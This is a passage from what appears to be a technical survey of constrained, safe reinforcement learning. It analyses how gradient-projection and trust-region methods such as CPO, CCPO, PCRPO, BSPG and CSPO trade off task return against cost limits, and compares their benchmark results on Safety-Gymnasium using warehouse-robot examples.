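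Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds with 10 random seeds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice to a goal while avoiding holes, and the holes are in different places in the second task. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that were important for the old task.

| Frozen Lake, after learning the second task | Ordinary retraining | Elastic weight consolidation | SafeAdapt |
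|---|---|---|---|
| Old task: share of critical states with a safe action | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Old task: share of trips without an unsafe action | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| New task: success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After ordinary retraining, the policy still chose safely in 88 per cent of the critical states, yet 90 per cent of its trips on the old task were unsafe. A few wrong choices on the usual route are enough to make nearly every trip unsafe. In the second grid world, where the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, all three methods had safe trips on the old task, but only SafeAdapt chose safely in every critical state. SafeAdapt also matched ordinary retraining on the new task, with an average reward of 0.96.

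SafeAdapt requires a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in every critical state, and a starting policy that passes the strict condition. The proof also assumes that the robot always takes its most probable action. A policy could pass while giving the unsafe action a 24 per cent probability, so a robot that sampled its actions from the policy could still cause harm. Learning algorithms commonly explore this way.

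The certificate covers only the old task, so it would not stop the agent from falling into a hole that exists only in the new one. The box may also contain no policy that does well on the new task. Anisimov and colleagues note that the box can become too small for larger networks, because the calculated ranges widen with each layer. On larger Frozen Lake grids, up to 8 by 8, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one at the largest size.

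## Why restricted updates slow or stop progress toward the goal

Even when a restriction works as intended, the robot usually learns more slowly, and sometimes it stops improving before it reaches the highest return the safety requirement allows. How much progress is lost depends primarily on the angle between the task gradient g and the safety gradient s.

### The price of a wide angle

Let ψ be the angle between g and s. When it exceeds 90 degrees, one-sided projection removes the component of g along s, which has length |g||cos ψ|. By Pythagoras, the remaining direction x has length |g| sin ψ. Since g·x = |x|², the predicted task gain per unit of step size is

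g·x = |g|² sin²ψ.

The unrestricted gradient would gain |g|², so projection keeps a fraction sin²ψ of that gain. One factor of sin ψ arises because the projected step is shorter than g, and the other because it points less directly along g. An algorithm that rescales every step to a fixed length avoids the loss from shortening and keeps a fraction sin ψ.

| Angle between g and s | Share of gain kept at a fixed learning rate | Steps for equal progress, fixed learning rate | Steps for equal progress, fixed length |
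|---|---|---|---|
| 108° (the running example) | 0.90 | 1.1 times as many | 1.05 times as many |
| 120° | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 150° | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 170° | 0.03 | 33 | 5.8 |
| 180° | 0 | No progress | No progress |

Moderate conflict therefore adds relatively few updates, but near-opposition adds a great many. Each update usually needs new data, so more updates also mean more trips. If the robot makes 50 trips per update and would need 100 updates without a restriction, a constant angle of 170 degrees raises the total from 5,000 trips to about 166,000. The last column also applies to CPO when the policy is exactly at its limit, provided one measures the angle using the distance that H defines.

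A higher learning rate can restore the speed, but only by taking longer steps. When the gradients for the goal and for safety are 170 degrees apart, a projected step has to be 5.8 times as long as the plain gradient step for the same first-order gain. The possible loss from curvature grows with the square of the step's length, so it is 33 times as large.

CCPO needs more steps than one-sided projection because it also improves safety. When g and s have the same length, CCPO gives half of the update to each objective, so it needs twice as many steps. If the angle between g and s is 150 degrees, that is eight times as many steps as the plain gradient needs.

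Several mild conflicts can add up to a severe one. If the safety gradients are perpendicular to each other and each conflicts with g, projection removes one component for each of them, and the share of the gain that remains is

1 − cos²ψ₁ − cos²ψ₂ − … − cos²ψ_m.

One constraint at 120 degrees leaves 75 per cent of the gain. Three such constraints leave 25 per cent, and four leave none. When safety gradients conflict with each other, the loss can be larger than the formula gives. In the earlier example with people and forklifts, the formula gives a remaining gain of 75 per cent, but the step from the quadratic program kept only a sixth of the original gain.

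### A route choice with a cost limit

Angles describe only a single update. To see where training ends, suppose the robot can take a shortcut through the packing area or a detour around it. The shortcut earns 10 and has a cost of 1, while the detour earns 4 and has no cost. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected return is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p, which must not exceed 0.3.

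If p is the only parameter, g is 6 and s is −1 at every p, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. One-sided projection then gives a zero step. If we take p as CCPO's measure of risk, CCPO falls back to following s alone. CPO with exact estimates moves to the best policy within the limit.

| Update rule | Starting from p = 0.8 | Starting from p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | Ends at p = 1, return 10, over the limit | Ends at p = 1, return 10, over the limit |
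| One-sided projection | Stays at p = 0.8, return 8.8, over the limit | Stays at p = 0, return 4 |
| CCPO's fallback | Ends at p = 0, return 4 | Stays at p = 0, return 4 |
| CPO with exact estimates | Ends at p = 0.3, return 5.8 | Ends at p = 0.3, return 5.8 |

No policy within the limit can achieve a return above 5.8, so the limit itself causes the drop from 10 to 5.8, and a better algorithm cannot avoid it. The update rule causes the further drop from 5.8 to 4 because it stops without using any of its slack. Slow learning is a separate problem. An algorithm that raises p by 0.001 per update needs 300 updates to get from 0 to 0.3, and one that raises it by 0.01 needs 30, but both end with a return of 5.8.

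Projection is right to stop at p = 0 if the designer requires that cost never rise, because the robot may not move to any other policy from there. If the designer only requires cost to stay below 0.3, stopping at p = 0 gives up 1.8 of return unnecessarily. CCPO moves to p = 0 because Hao and colleagues designed it to bring risk close to its lowest achievable level, not to a chosen limit.

### Which losses are intended

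Restricted updates can be defended on the grounds that the designer accepted slower learning in exchange for safety. At 170 degrees, learning with the plain gradient is 33 times faster because nearly all of the gain comes from behaviour that makes the robot more dangerous. Extra updates in a simulator use computing time, whereas fast learning on a working warehouse floor could break someone's leg. By this argument, the results of restricted updates should be compared with the best policy that satisfies the requirement, which earns 5.8 in the route example, rather than with the policy that earns 10.

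A loss of reward is defensible when the safety requirement itself makes it unavoidable, and experiments do show such losses. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn from images, varied the cost limit for a Lagrangian method. The method stayed within each limit, and tighter limits led to lower rewards.

Some results fit this pattern less well. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on a cost for actuator power. With CPO, the two stricter limits gave lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones. With CUP, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing of all. A looser limit permits every policy that a stricter one does, so it cannot lower the best attainable return. Accuracy is not quite the same as return, and each limit had only three training runs, but CUP's result looks like a failure of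 learning or chance rather than performance given up for safety. Both methods also finished their 5 million training steps with costs above the strictest limit.

A low score under a tight limit is hard to interpret. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* tested a uniform cost limit of 20 on six tasks. On two of them, pushing a box and pressing buttons, none of the four methods achieved a return above 2.7. Perhaps no good policy exists within that limit, or perhaps the methods failed to find one. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) notes that an agent already within its safety budget can often get more reward through a more refined strategy.

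### Moving towards the limit from below

Unused slack is what Fan and colleagues set out to recover in August 2026 with the boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG), the method described earlier that pulls cost towards its limit from either side. They first calculate what slack is worth. If a policy is below its limit and raising cost also raises return, so that g·b > 0, then a short step along the cost gradient b gains about

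(g·b)/|b|²

of return for each unit of slack it uses. In the running example this is 0.5. In the route example it is 6, so the slack of 0.3 at p = 0 is worth 1.8, exactly the missing return.

BSPG therefore adds a pull towards the limit to the projected task gradient. With c for the amount by which cost exceeds the limit (negative when there is slack) and κ for the strength of the pull, the update direction is

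x = g − (g·b/|b|²)b − κc b/|b|.

The same direction can be written as g − νb, with a penalty weight

ν = g·b/|b|² + κc/|b|.

BSPG recalculates ν at each update and, unlike a Lagrangian method, lets it become negative. In the route example, the projected gradient is zero but the pull is not, so BSPG moves to p = 0.3 from either side.

The pull can also be too strong. The table shows the running example with κ = 1.

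| Cost relative to its limit | Weight ν | Direction x | Predicted task change | Predicted cost change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 below | −3.04 | (5.04, −2.04) | +8.04 | +7.07 |
| 0.71 below | 0 | (2, 1) | +5.00 | +1.00 |
| At the limit | 0.50 | (1.5, 1.5) | +4.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 above | 0.64 | (1.36, 1.64) | +4.36 | −0.28 |
| 7 above | 5.45 | (−3.45, 6.45) | −0.45 | −9.90 |

With a slack of 5, BSPG makes the robot plan its path later, even though early planning helps both the task and safety. This happens because the update rule favors higher cost, and late planning raises cost. A step in the first row's direction gains a third less return than a step of the same length along g, and uses almost three times as much slack. The practical algorithm can prevent this by capping the measured gap between cost and limit. In the running example, a cap of 0.71 would keep ν from going below zero.

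BSPG also assumes that the best permitted policy lies at the limit, but a designer may not know whether it does. Suppose the short cut is blocked by pallets and now earns only 2. The return becomes 4 − 2p, and the best choice is p = 0, which is also the safest. BSPG still moves to p = 0.3, where the return is 3.4, so the robot earns less and is more dangerous. The mistake is visible in the weight, which is −2 at p = 0.3. A negative weight at the limit means that lowering cost would raise return. The convergence theorem of Fan and colleagues allows for such endpoints, because it guarantees a weight of at least zero only if the endpoint is a local best among the permitted policies.

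From an unsafe start, BSPG approaches the limit without ever getting below it. If κ times the learning rate is 0.1, the excess in the route example shrinks by 10 per cent per update. Starting from p = 0.8, the excess takes 22 updates to fall from 0.5 to below 0.05, and some always remains. The general guarantee is weaker, because for a fixed number of updates T, the bound on the average squared gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the typical gap could take 16 times as many updates. A policy exactly at its limit also has no margin for error, so a designer who wants one has to set a lower limit.

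The proofs assume exact gradients and a cost gradient that never vanishes. The practical version scales both gradients to length 1 and estimates the gap from a learned critic and sampled costs. Fan and colleagues do not claim that their theory covers this version. They tested it on one simulated navigation task, where it earned more reward than CRPO and another gradient method. Its cost stayed near the limit, while the other two methods' costs settled well below it. They note that one task does not establish a general ranking.

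### When recovery leads away from the best safe policy

When a policy starts above its cost limit, the updates that bring it back under the limit may rule out the best safe behaviour. Wagner and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which CPO does this. In warehouse terms, the robot first decides whether to enter the packing area and, if it enters, whether to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast can hurt someone, while driving slowly is safe and completes the delivery. The cost limit is zero, and the best policy always enters and drives slowly.

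Suppose the robot starts by entering on 20 per cent of trips and driving fast on half of those. It can lower its expected cost by entering less often or by driving slowly more often. CPO's recovery step is chosen to give the largest total reduction in cost within the trust region. Entering more often would raise the cost and use up part of the permitted KL divergence, so no recovery step does it. The robot therefore never completes more than 20 per cent of its deliveries, although it could complete all of them safely.

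Recovery never ends because the cost never reaches exactly zero. The KL divergence from a policy that sometimes drives fast to one that never does is infinite, so no step within a finite trust region can eliminate speeding entirely. A limit of 0.01 would remove the trap, because CPO could return to ordinary steps once the robot drove fast on fewer than 1 per cent of its visits, and could then raise the entry rate to 100 per cent. The example is thus an objection to combining CPO with a limit of exactly zero, which Wagner and colleagues consider the right limit for collisions.

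Safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO) is a remedy that requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, leaving the rest of the permitted change for the task. The warehouse robot can then devote more of each update to learning to slow down and less to staying away. For a finite problem and any share below 100 per cent, the ideal update provably converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the highest return among policies with that cost.

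The practical version is less efficient than the ideal one. To avoid solving the full problem, it mixes TRPO's task step with the pure recovery step in the proportion that gives the required reduction. A mixture of two steps that point in different directions is shorter than either, so it leaves part of the trust region unused. The results below are for the running example with a trust region of radius 1.

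| Share of the largest cost reduction | Predicted cost change | Task change, ideal update | Task change, practical mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a recovery step) | −1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 70% | −0.99 | +1.02 | −0.04 |
| 50% | −0.71 | +1.48 | +0.41 |

If the algorithm solves the problem exactly, requiring 70 per cent of the cost reduction turns a loss of return into a clear gain, but the mixture still loses a little return. The theorem for the practical version guarantees no fall in return only when the pure recovery step doesn't lower return, and in this case that step does. With a smaller share, the robot removes less cost per update and spends more of its training violating the constraint. That is acceptable in a simulator, where SB-TRPO is meant to train.

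A better starting policy avoids most of the recovery. If the robot began by entering on 90 per cent of trips, it would lose only a tenth of its deliveries to the same trap. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents PLS, a method that trains a starting policy offline, using recorded data instead of running the robot. The policy takes a target return as an input. PLS then tries different targets on the real task, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. In the experiments, PLS stayed within the safety limit during and after this search, and one policy could be used for several limits.

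PLS does most of its computation during offline training, which requires data collected beforehand. The later search changes only the target, so it cannot find a route that the policy did not learn from that data.

### States the robot has to visit to learn

A starting policy can also be too safe to learn from. In the route example, CPO moves from p = 0 to p = 0.3 only because we gave it the exact gradient. A robot that learns from its own trips has no data about the short cut at p = 0, so its estimate of the task gradient is zero and its policy doesn't change. Even at p = 0.001, a batch of 50 trips has only a 5 per cent chance of including at least one by the short cut.

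A cost limit can slow down the practice that would make a behaviour safe. Suppose cost is the average number of time steps per trip that a robot spends too close to someone. A robot that is new to the packing area spends 3 such steps each time it crosses, and practice would reduce this to 0.5. With a limit of 1, the trained robot could cross on every trip. The untrained robot can cross on at most one trip in three, so it needs three times as many trips to get the same experience as it would without the limit. With a limit of 0.1, it can cross on at most one trip in 30. If its current cost is zero and cost must never rise, it cannot practise crossing at all.

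One answer is to start with a loose limit and tighten it, as *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) does. Its method multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the cost so far in the trip plus the predicted future cost. With a limit of 25 and the paper's example setting, the weight is nearly 1 at a total of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −26 at 28. Above the limit, rewards turn into heavy penalties, so a robot that has not yet learned to keep its cost down may do best by earning nothing.

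Zhang and Guo begin with a threshold above the real limit and lower it linearly. They argue that early cost estimates are poor and that an agent may otherwise settle in a safe region before it has explored. Gu and colleagues went further in some simulated tests, ignoring safety altogether for the first 640,000 steps.

Tightening the threshold gradually allows more harm during training, and we can estimate how much in advance. Suppose the threshold falls steadily from 12 to 5 time steps per trip within a metre of a person, over 700 updates with 50 trips each, and the robot's average falls with it. Over those 35,000 trips, the robot averages 3.5 time steps per trip above the final limit, or 122,500 extra time steps in total. This does no damage in a simulator, but on a real warehouse floor the schedule would defeat the purpose of the limit.

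### False conflicts from noisy gradients

Some restrictions respond to a conflict that isn't there. An algorithm tests for conflict using estimates of g and s, and it usually calculates both from the same trips. Their errors are then related. Suppose a batch contains N independent decisions, and write φ for ∇_θ log π_θ(a | z), the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the algorithm averages Aφ to estimate g and −A_C φ to estimate s, the average value of the estimated inner product is

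(1 − 1/N) g·s − (1/N) E[A A_C |φ|²].

The second term arises because each decision is multiplied by itself, whether or not the gradients truly conflict. It makes the estimate too low whenever rewarding actions also tend to be costly. Suppose the true g·s is +1, the average of A A_C |φ|² is 100, and N is 50. The estimate is then about −1 on average, and the algorithm will often treat gradients that agree as conflicting. With 500 decisions, the average estimate is +0.8. Estimating g from one half of the batch and s from the other would remove this error, but each gradient would be noisier.

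A false conflict slows progress more under some methods than others. In a large network, random noise is nearly perpendicular to g, so one-sided projection against pure noise removes almost nothing. CCPO is more sensitive because it changes its rule when the estimated angle between the gradients crosses 90 degrees. If the gradients have equal length, its predicted task gain halves at that point. The slowdown would be greatest for a robot with a single relevant parameter, because projection would cancel every step in which the estimated gradients had opposite signs.

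Gu and colleagues also note that the weights that combine the gradients depend on the same noisy estimates as the gradients themselves, which can bias the combined direction. Earlier research found that such methods may then fail to converge to an optimal solution. Gu and colleagues suggest training the critics for enough iterations to make the noise small, which takes more computation.

PCRPO's slack band also limits the damage from false conflicts, which have no effect below the band because the algorithm follows g alone there. But a fixed band can stop progress. In the route example, suppose the band runs from 0.2 to 0.4. The gradients are exactly opposite, so the projected mixture is zero everywhere inside the band. A robot that starts at p = 0 stops as soon as it enters the band, with p near 0.2 and a return of about 5.2. A robot that starts at p = 0.8 stops near p = 0.4, above the limit.

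Shrinking the band during training brings both robots close to 0.3. Gu and colleagues report that the cost settled at the limit when they did this on a simulated walking task. But once the band has closed, the algorithm again alternates between pure task steps and pure safety steps, and a noisy cost estimate can trigger either at the wrong time.

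## What experiments show about safety and task performance

How much restricted updates slow learning depends on how often the gradients conflict, which can only be measured by experiment. Most of the recent experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks developed from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019.

### The goal tasks

In Safety-Gymnasium's goal tasks, a robot crosses a flat floor to reach a marked goal. Its reward at each time step is the distance it has moved closer to the goal, plus a bonus of 1 when it arrives. The simulator then places a new goal, and the task repeats until the episode ends, usually after 1,000 steps. The robot can drive through circular hazard zones on the floor, but each time step inside one adds 1 to the cost. Harder versions add more hazards and fragile objects that the robot must not hit.

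The distance reward does not depend on the route. If the robot moves away from the goal to get around a hazard, it loses some reward but regains it when it returns. A detour therefore lowers the return only by leaving less time for further goals. If the robot has to come 1.4 metres closer to reach each goal, each goal adds 2.4 to the return, so a return of 24 means that the robot reached ten goals.

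A robot that never moves has a return of zero and, unless it starts in a hazard, no safety violations. A low violation rate is therefore useful only if the return is also reasonable.

### CCPO on four robots

Hao and colleagues compared CCPO with seven other methods on four goal tasks. PointGoal uses a simple robot that drives and turns, CarGoal a robot with two driven wheels, DoggoGoal a four-legged robot, and RacecarGoal a robot that steers like a car.

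Three of the baselines have not been described yet. PPO-Lag is a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that discourages large policy changes by clipping its objective. P3O is PPO with a fixed penalty for exceeding the cost limit. Feasible region iteration (FRI) learns the states from which the robot can stay safe.

Each cell gives the violation rate and then the return, averaged over the last 10 per cent of training and five random seeds.

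| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.91%, 23.72 | 0.48%, 28.61 | 0.30%, 25.06 | 4.49%, 13.86 |
| CPO | 50.17%, 22.37 | 46.89%, 12.68 | 4.79%, 25.67 | 26.12%, 17.70 |
| PCRPO | 42.79%, 22.03 | 11.88%, 24.87 | 16.82%, 8.78 | 6.62%, 15.24 |
| PPO-Lag | 46.50%, 19.25 | 48.47%, 25.75 | 3.29%, 21.91 | 17.63%, 3.28 |
| CUP | 41.11%, 21.03 | 16.50%, −1.36 | 2.10%, 17.51 | 15.23%, 4.01 |
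| FOCOPS | 61.82%, 9.19 | 62.44%, 13.09 | 7.83%, 9.89 | 8.06%, 1.93 |
| P3O | 17.44%, 6.78 | 12.62%, 7.79 | 1.76%, 18.16 | 7.34%, 0.62 |
| FRI | 4.78%, 18.09 | 6.56%, 30.71 | 8.29%, 10.06 | 83.55%, 25.86 |

On PointGoal, CCPO had far fewer violations than CPO, a difference of about 27 times its standard error (the amount by which chance alone would typically change it). CCPO's return was also slightly higher, but only by about one standard error. The results therefore show no loss of task performance here, and the small gain could easily be due to chance.

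The RacecarGoal results show a trade-off between safety and return. CCPO had the fewest violations, but its return was 22 per cent below CPO's and 9 per cent below PCRPO's. The gap with CPO is much larger than the variation between seeds, but the gap with PCRPO is less certain because PCRPO's return varied more. FRI's return was almost twice CCPO's, but its violation rate was 84 per cent.

On DoggoGoal, the returns of CCPO and CPO are too close to tell apart. On CarGoal, CCPO's return was more than twice CPO's and 7 per cent lower than FRI's, but CCPO had far fewer violations than FRI. The comparison with CPO is doubtful, however, because CPO did much better on CarGoal in another paper.

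Belouadah and colleagues tested five of the same baselines when they evaluated CSPO. The table compares the returns of CPO, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS on two tasks.

| Method and task | Return in the CCPO paper | Return in the CSPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, PointGoal | 22.37 | 22.58 |
| CPO, CarGoal | 12.68 | 26.67 |
| PPO-Lag, PointGoal | 19.25 | 21.78 |
| PPO-Lag, CarGoal | 25.75 | 27.70 |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal | 9.19 | 15.56 |
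| FOCOPS, CarGoal | 13.09 | 20.78 |

All three methods scored lower in the CCPO paper. Random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain CPO's lower score on CarGoal, because the standard deviation across the five seeds was only 0.48. The two teams may have used different cost limits, difficulty levels or amounts of training. If CPO's return were 26.67, CCPO's lead on CarGoal would shrink from 15.9 to 1.9.

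### What the violation rate measures

Hao and colleagues do not define when an episode counts as a violation. They also do not report the baselines' cost limits, the difficulty level or the number of training steps, although they say all methods had comparable networks and training budgets. These details matter because most of the baselines limit the average cost rather than the share of episodes with a violation.

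Suppose an episode counts as a violation if the robot enters a hazard at all. A policy that spends one time step in a hazard in every episode would have a violation rate of 100 per cent, although its average cost of 1 is well within a limit of 25. A policy that spends 600 steps in hazards in one episode out of twenty would have a violation rate of 5 per cent, but its average cost of 30 would exceed the limit.

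Alternatively, an episode may count as a violation if its cost exceeds the limit. A policy whose average cost equals the limit would then violate it in about half of its episodes, if costs are spread evenly around the average. CPO's violation rates of 50 per cent on PointGoal and 47 per cent on CarGoal fit this explanation well, as do PPO-Lag's rates of 47 and 48 per cent. Both methods may therefore have satisfied their constraint on average cost.

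Under either definition, CCPO has an advantage because it has no cost limit and keeps reducing risk, while most of the baselines may incur cost up to their limits. The table therefore partly compares different safety requirements. A fairer test would lower the baselines' limits until their violation rates matched CCPO's, and then compare returns.

The violations still matter. If a hazard represents a person, a designer would prefer CCPO's PointGoal policy to CPO's, regardless of the limit CPO was given. But the result would not show that CCPO's way of restricting the update is better than CPO's.

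### Projection or a better risk signal?

CCPO combines the gradients differently from CPO and replaces expected cost with a learned estimate of future violations. Hao and colleagues did not test these changes separately, but comparing CCPO with two of their baselines gives some indication of each change's effect. PCRPO applies the same two projections as CCPO to the gradient of expected cost. FRI learns a risk estimate similar to CCPO's but does not project gradients.

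On PointGoal, FRI had almost the same violation rate as CCPO, while PCRPO's was almost nine times as high. This suggests that the risk signal, or the absence of a cost limit, matters more there than projection. FRI also had fewer violations than PCRPO on CarGoal and DoggoGoal, although its DoggoGoal results varied widely between seeds. On RacecarGoal, PCRPO had the lower violation rate, at 6.62 per cent compared with 83.55 per cent for FRI.

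These comparisons are rough because FRI also uses a different learning algorithm, which reuses data from earlier policies. Two further experiments would separate the effects of CCPO's projection and its risk signal. One would run the projection with ordinary expected cost, and the other would use the risk signal in a Lagrangian method.

Gu and colleagues tested part of the projection separately, using a version of PCRPO that projected only the safety gradient. Its updates could therefore still harm safety. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, this version did worse than full PCRPO on both reward and safety. The result supports removing the harmful part of the task gradient, but it comes from a single task.

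The same paper compares PCRPO with CRPO, which switches between task steps and cost steps. The tests used Safety-MuJoCo, a benchmark built by Gu and colleagues, in which the cost covers falls and joint limits as well as speed. PCRPO achieved higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on a walking task and the stand-up task. On the walking task, Gu and colleagues also tried four settings of the band around the cost limit, and all four balanced reward and safety better than CRPO. In the comparisons with CRPO, training ignored safety at first, so the results do not show how safe either method would be from the start.

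PCRPO did not outperform other methods on every robot. Gu and colleagues found that PCRPO was safer than CUP on two speed-limit tasks, earning more reward on one and a comparable amount on the other. Hao and colleagues found that PCRPO beat CUP in both safety and reward on CarGoal and RacecarGoal, but was much worse in both on DoggoGoal.

### The emergency-braking test

Hao and colleagues also used a problem small enough that the best possible policy can be calculated. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle, and the controller decides how hard to brake. The state is the vehicle's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The safety requirement is to avoid hitting the obstacle. The task cost adds up braking effort, changes in acceleration, speed during the approach and final speed.

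After 1,600 updates, every method was tested from the same 15 starting states. CCPO stopped safely from all of them, with an average task cost 1.05 per cent above the optimum. CPO was also safe from all 15 states, but its average task cost was 39.44 per cent above the optimum. PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP each failed to meet the stopping condition from at least one state. In a further evaluation, CCPO's task cost was on average 1.42 per cent above the optimum, and at most 4.90 per cent above it.

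If the best possible policy had a task cost of 100, CCPO's would be about 101 and CPO's about 139. Both methods were safe after the same number of updates, so the violation rate does not complicate this comparison. CCPO did no worse than CPO here, even though it requires task and safety to improve together.

The test is still an easy case for improving safety and task performance together, because the task cost penalises speed and so gives the controller a reason to slow down. The two goals would conflict more for a delivery robot that earns more by driving faster. CPO's gap may also have arisen because it was learning slowly or because it had settled on an overly cautious policy.

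### Results at a shared cost limit

Belouadah and colleagues give a clearer picture of methods that limit average cost. They tested twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the same software library, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows six methods on PointGoal and on Humanoid, where a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. The figures cover the last 100 rounds of training and are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

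| Method | PointGoal return | PointGoal cost | Humanoid return | Humanoid cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.79 | 23.7 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| CPO | 22.58 | 26.9 | 6,213 | 18.3 |
| PPO-Lag | 21.78 | 22.0 | 6,415 | 25.5 |
| PCPO | 19.82 | 27.1 | 4,706 | 14.7 |
| C-TRPO | 19.34 | 24.8 | 5,451 | 15.9 |
| FOCOPS | 15.56 | 30.8 | 5,296 | 26.7 |

The CSPO paper's results for CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO are closer to an independent comparison than those in the papers that introduced these methods, because CSPO's developers had less at stake in how the three ranked against each other than in how CSPO performed.

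PCPO shows the clearest loss of performance. Its return was 24 per cent below CPO's on Humanoid and 43 per cent below on Ant, a similar task with a four-legged robot. The two methods had almost the same cost on Ant (18.5 for PCPO and 19.6 for CPO). The cost limit cannot explain the lower returns, because CPO stayed within it on both tasks and still had higher returns. PCPO takes shorter steps when the gradients conflict strongly, which may partly explain the difference.

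C-TRPO's return was 14 per cent lower than CPO's on PointGoal and 12 per cent lower on Humanoid. On PointGoal, C-TRPO met the cost limit and CPO did not, but meeting the limit did not require a return as low as C-TRPO's, since CSPO and PPO-Lag also met it with higher returns. On CarGoal, C-TRPO had a lower return than CPO (23.07 compared with 26.67) and a higher cost (28.3 compared with 27.4). On Ant, the two methods had about the same return.

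CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the limit on all four navigation tasks, though its lead was sometimes small. On PointGoal, its confidence interval overlaps with that of APPO, which had a return of 23.12 at a cost of 24.3. APPO also adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian but does not account for how steeply cost changes. On HalfCheetah, another speed-limit task, CSPO had a return of 2,008, while C-TRPO reached 2,749 at a slightly lower cost.

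In the 2019 Safety Gym study, CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. In the newer tests, CPO's returns were close to PPO-Lag's on most tasks, but it exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, by 8 to 33 per cent. PPO-Lag exceeded it on two, by 3 and 7 per cent. On Humanoid and Ant, CPO stayed well below the limit and had slightly lower returns than PPO-Lag.

### Violations during training

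A policy's final cost does not show how much harm it caused while learning. Suppose two robots finish training with a cost of 24, under a limit of 25, but one spent 100 updates at a cost of 26 and the other spent 100 updates at 35. The second robot accumulated ten times as much cost above the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues measured cost regret, the sum of the amounts by which expected cost exceeds its limit over all training iterations. They compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 10 million steps with five seeds, and pooled the results.

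C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best methods, and its final cost was within the limit, while CPO and CUP finished above it. TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, also finished within the limit but had notably higher cost regret because its cost oscillated more. PCPO had about the same cost regret as C-TRPO. P3O had lower regret but also a lower return, which Milosevic and colleagues attribute to its wide margin below the limit. The route example showed the same loss from unused slack.

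Part of C-TRPO's safety comes from its recovery rule, which keeps lowering cost until the policy is 20 per cent below the limit. In experiments with and without this rule, it made both CPO and C-TRPO safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO had less cost regret without the rule than CPO had with it, so the narrower trust region also improves safety.

On most tasks, the barrier strength β had little effect on return up to a value of 1. Above that, return began to fall, partly because the estimated barrier is noisier than the estimated KL divergence. The protection also depends on accurate cost estimates. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to these estimates on Ant, cost regret rose with the noise and the final reward fell slightly.

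Belouadah and colleagues measured how long each violation lasted by counting the training rounds, or epochs, from its start until the average cost was back within the limit. They also grouped CSPO's violations by how sensitive the cost was to changes in the parameters.

| Task | Recovery when cost was least sensitive | Recovery when cost was most sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 epochs | 5.25 epochs |
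| Humanoid | 2.33 epochs | 6.17 epochs |
| HalfCheetah | 4.19 epochs | 7.45 epochs |

CSPO takes longer to recover where cost is sensitive because its corrective steps are shorter there. Its return hardly changed during recovery in either case. On PointGoal, however, a stronger correction brought the policy back within the limit sooner but temporarily reduced reward.

The measured violation rate excludes the first 30 per cent of training, which may be the most dangerous part.

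### Final return and learning speed

The results above mostly compare policies at the end of training, which doesn't show how quickly each method learned. Suppose two methods both reach a return of 22 after 10 million steps, but one passes 20 after 2 million steps and the other after 8 million. On a physical robot that makes ten decisions per second, the first would need a little over two days to pass 20 and the second more than nine.

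The same problem affects the methods that finished with lower returns. PCPO's final return on Ant is not enough to tell whether its policy had stopped improving, which would be a lasting loss of performance, or was learning more slowly and would have caught up with CPO with more training.

In the braking test, CCPO was much closer to the optimum than CPO after the same number of updates. Gu and colleagues report that on a speed-limit task with the Ant robot, PCRPO converged faster than PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lag and kept to the limit throughout. These results show that a method can restrict its updates without learning more slowly than other safe methods, but not that it learns as fast as it would without any restriction.

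Better safety may also speed up learning. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) argue in *SGPC* that a Lagrangian method whose cost oscillates around the limit may collect less data from safe policies, and its reward estimates for them may be unreliable. Keeping the policy inside the safe set could therefore help the agent find better safe behaviour.

Liu and colleagues' method tries small random changes to each action the policy proposes. If a change lowers the predicted excess cost by enough to justify it, the algorithm trains the policy towards the changed action. The correction applies only during training and never changes the action the robot takes. They report fewer violations and smaller swings in cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with competitive or better returns. These results fit their argument, but fewer violations and a good final return are also possible with slower learning.

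To measure a slowdown directly, an experimenter could choose a target return that every method can reach within the cost limit, then count the steps each method needs to reach the target and keep its cost within the limit. The results should include runs that never meet both conditions, because leaving them out would make unreliable methods look fast. Running the same algorithm with and without the restriction would separate its effect from other differences between methods. Recording the angle between the task and safety gradients at each update would show whether learning slows most when the gradients conflict most, as expected from the geometry.

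## Gradient projection in language-model training

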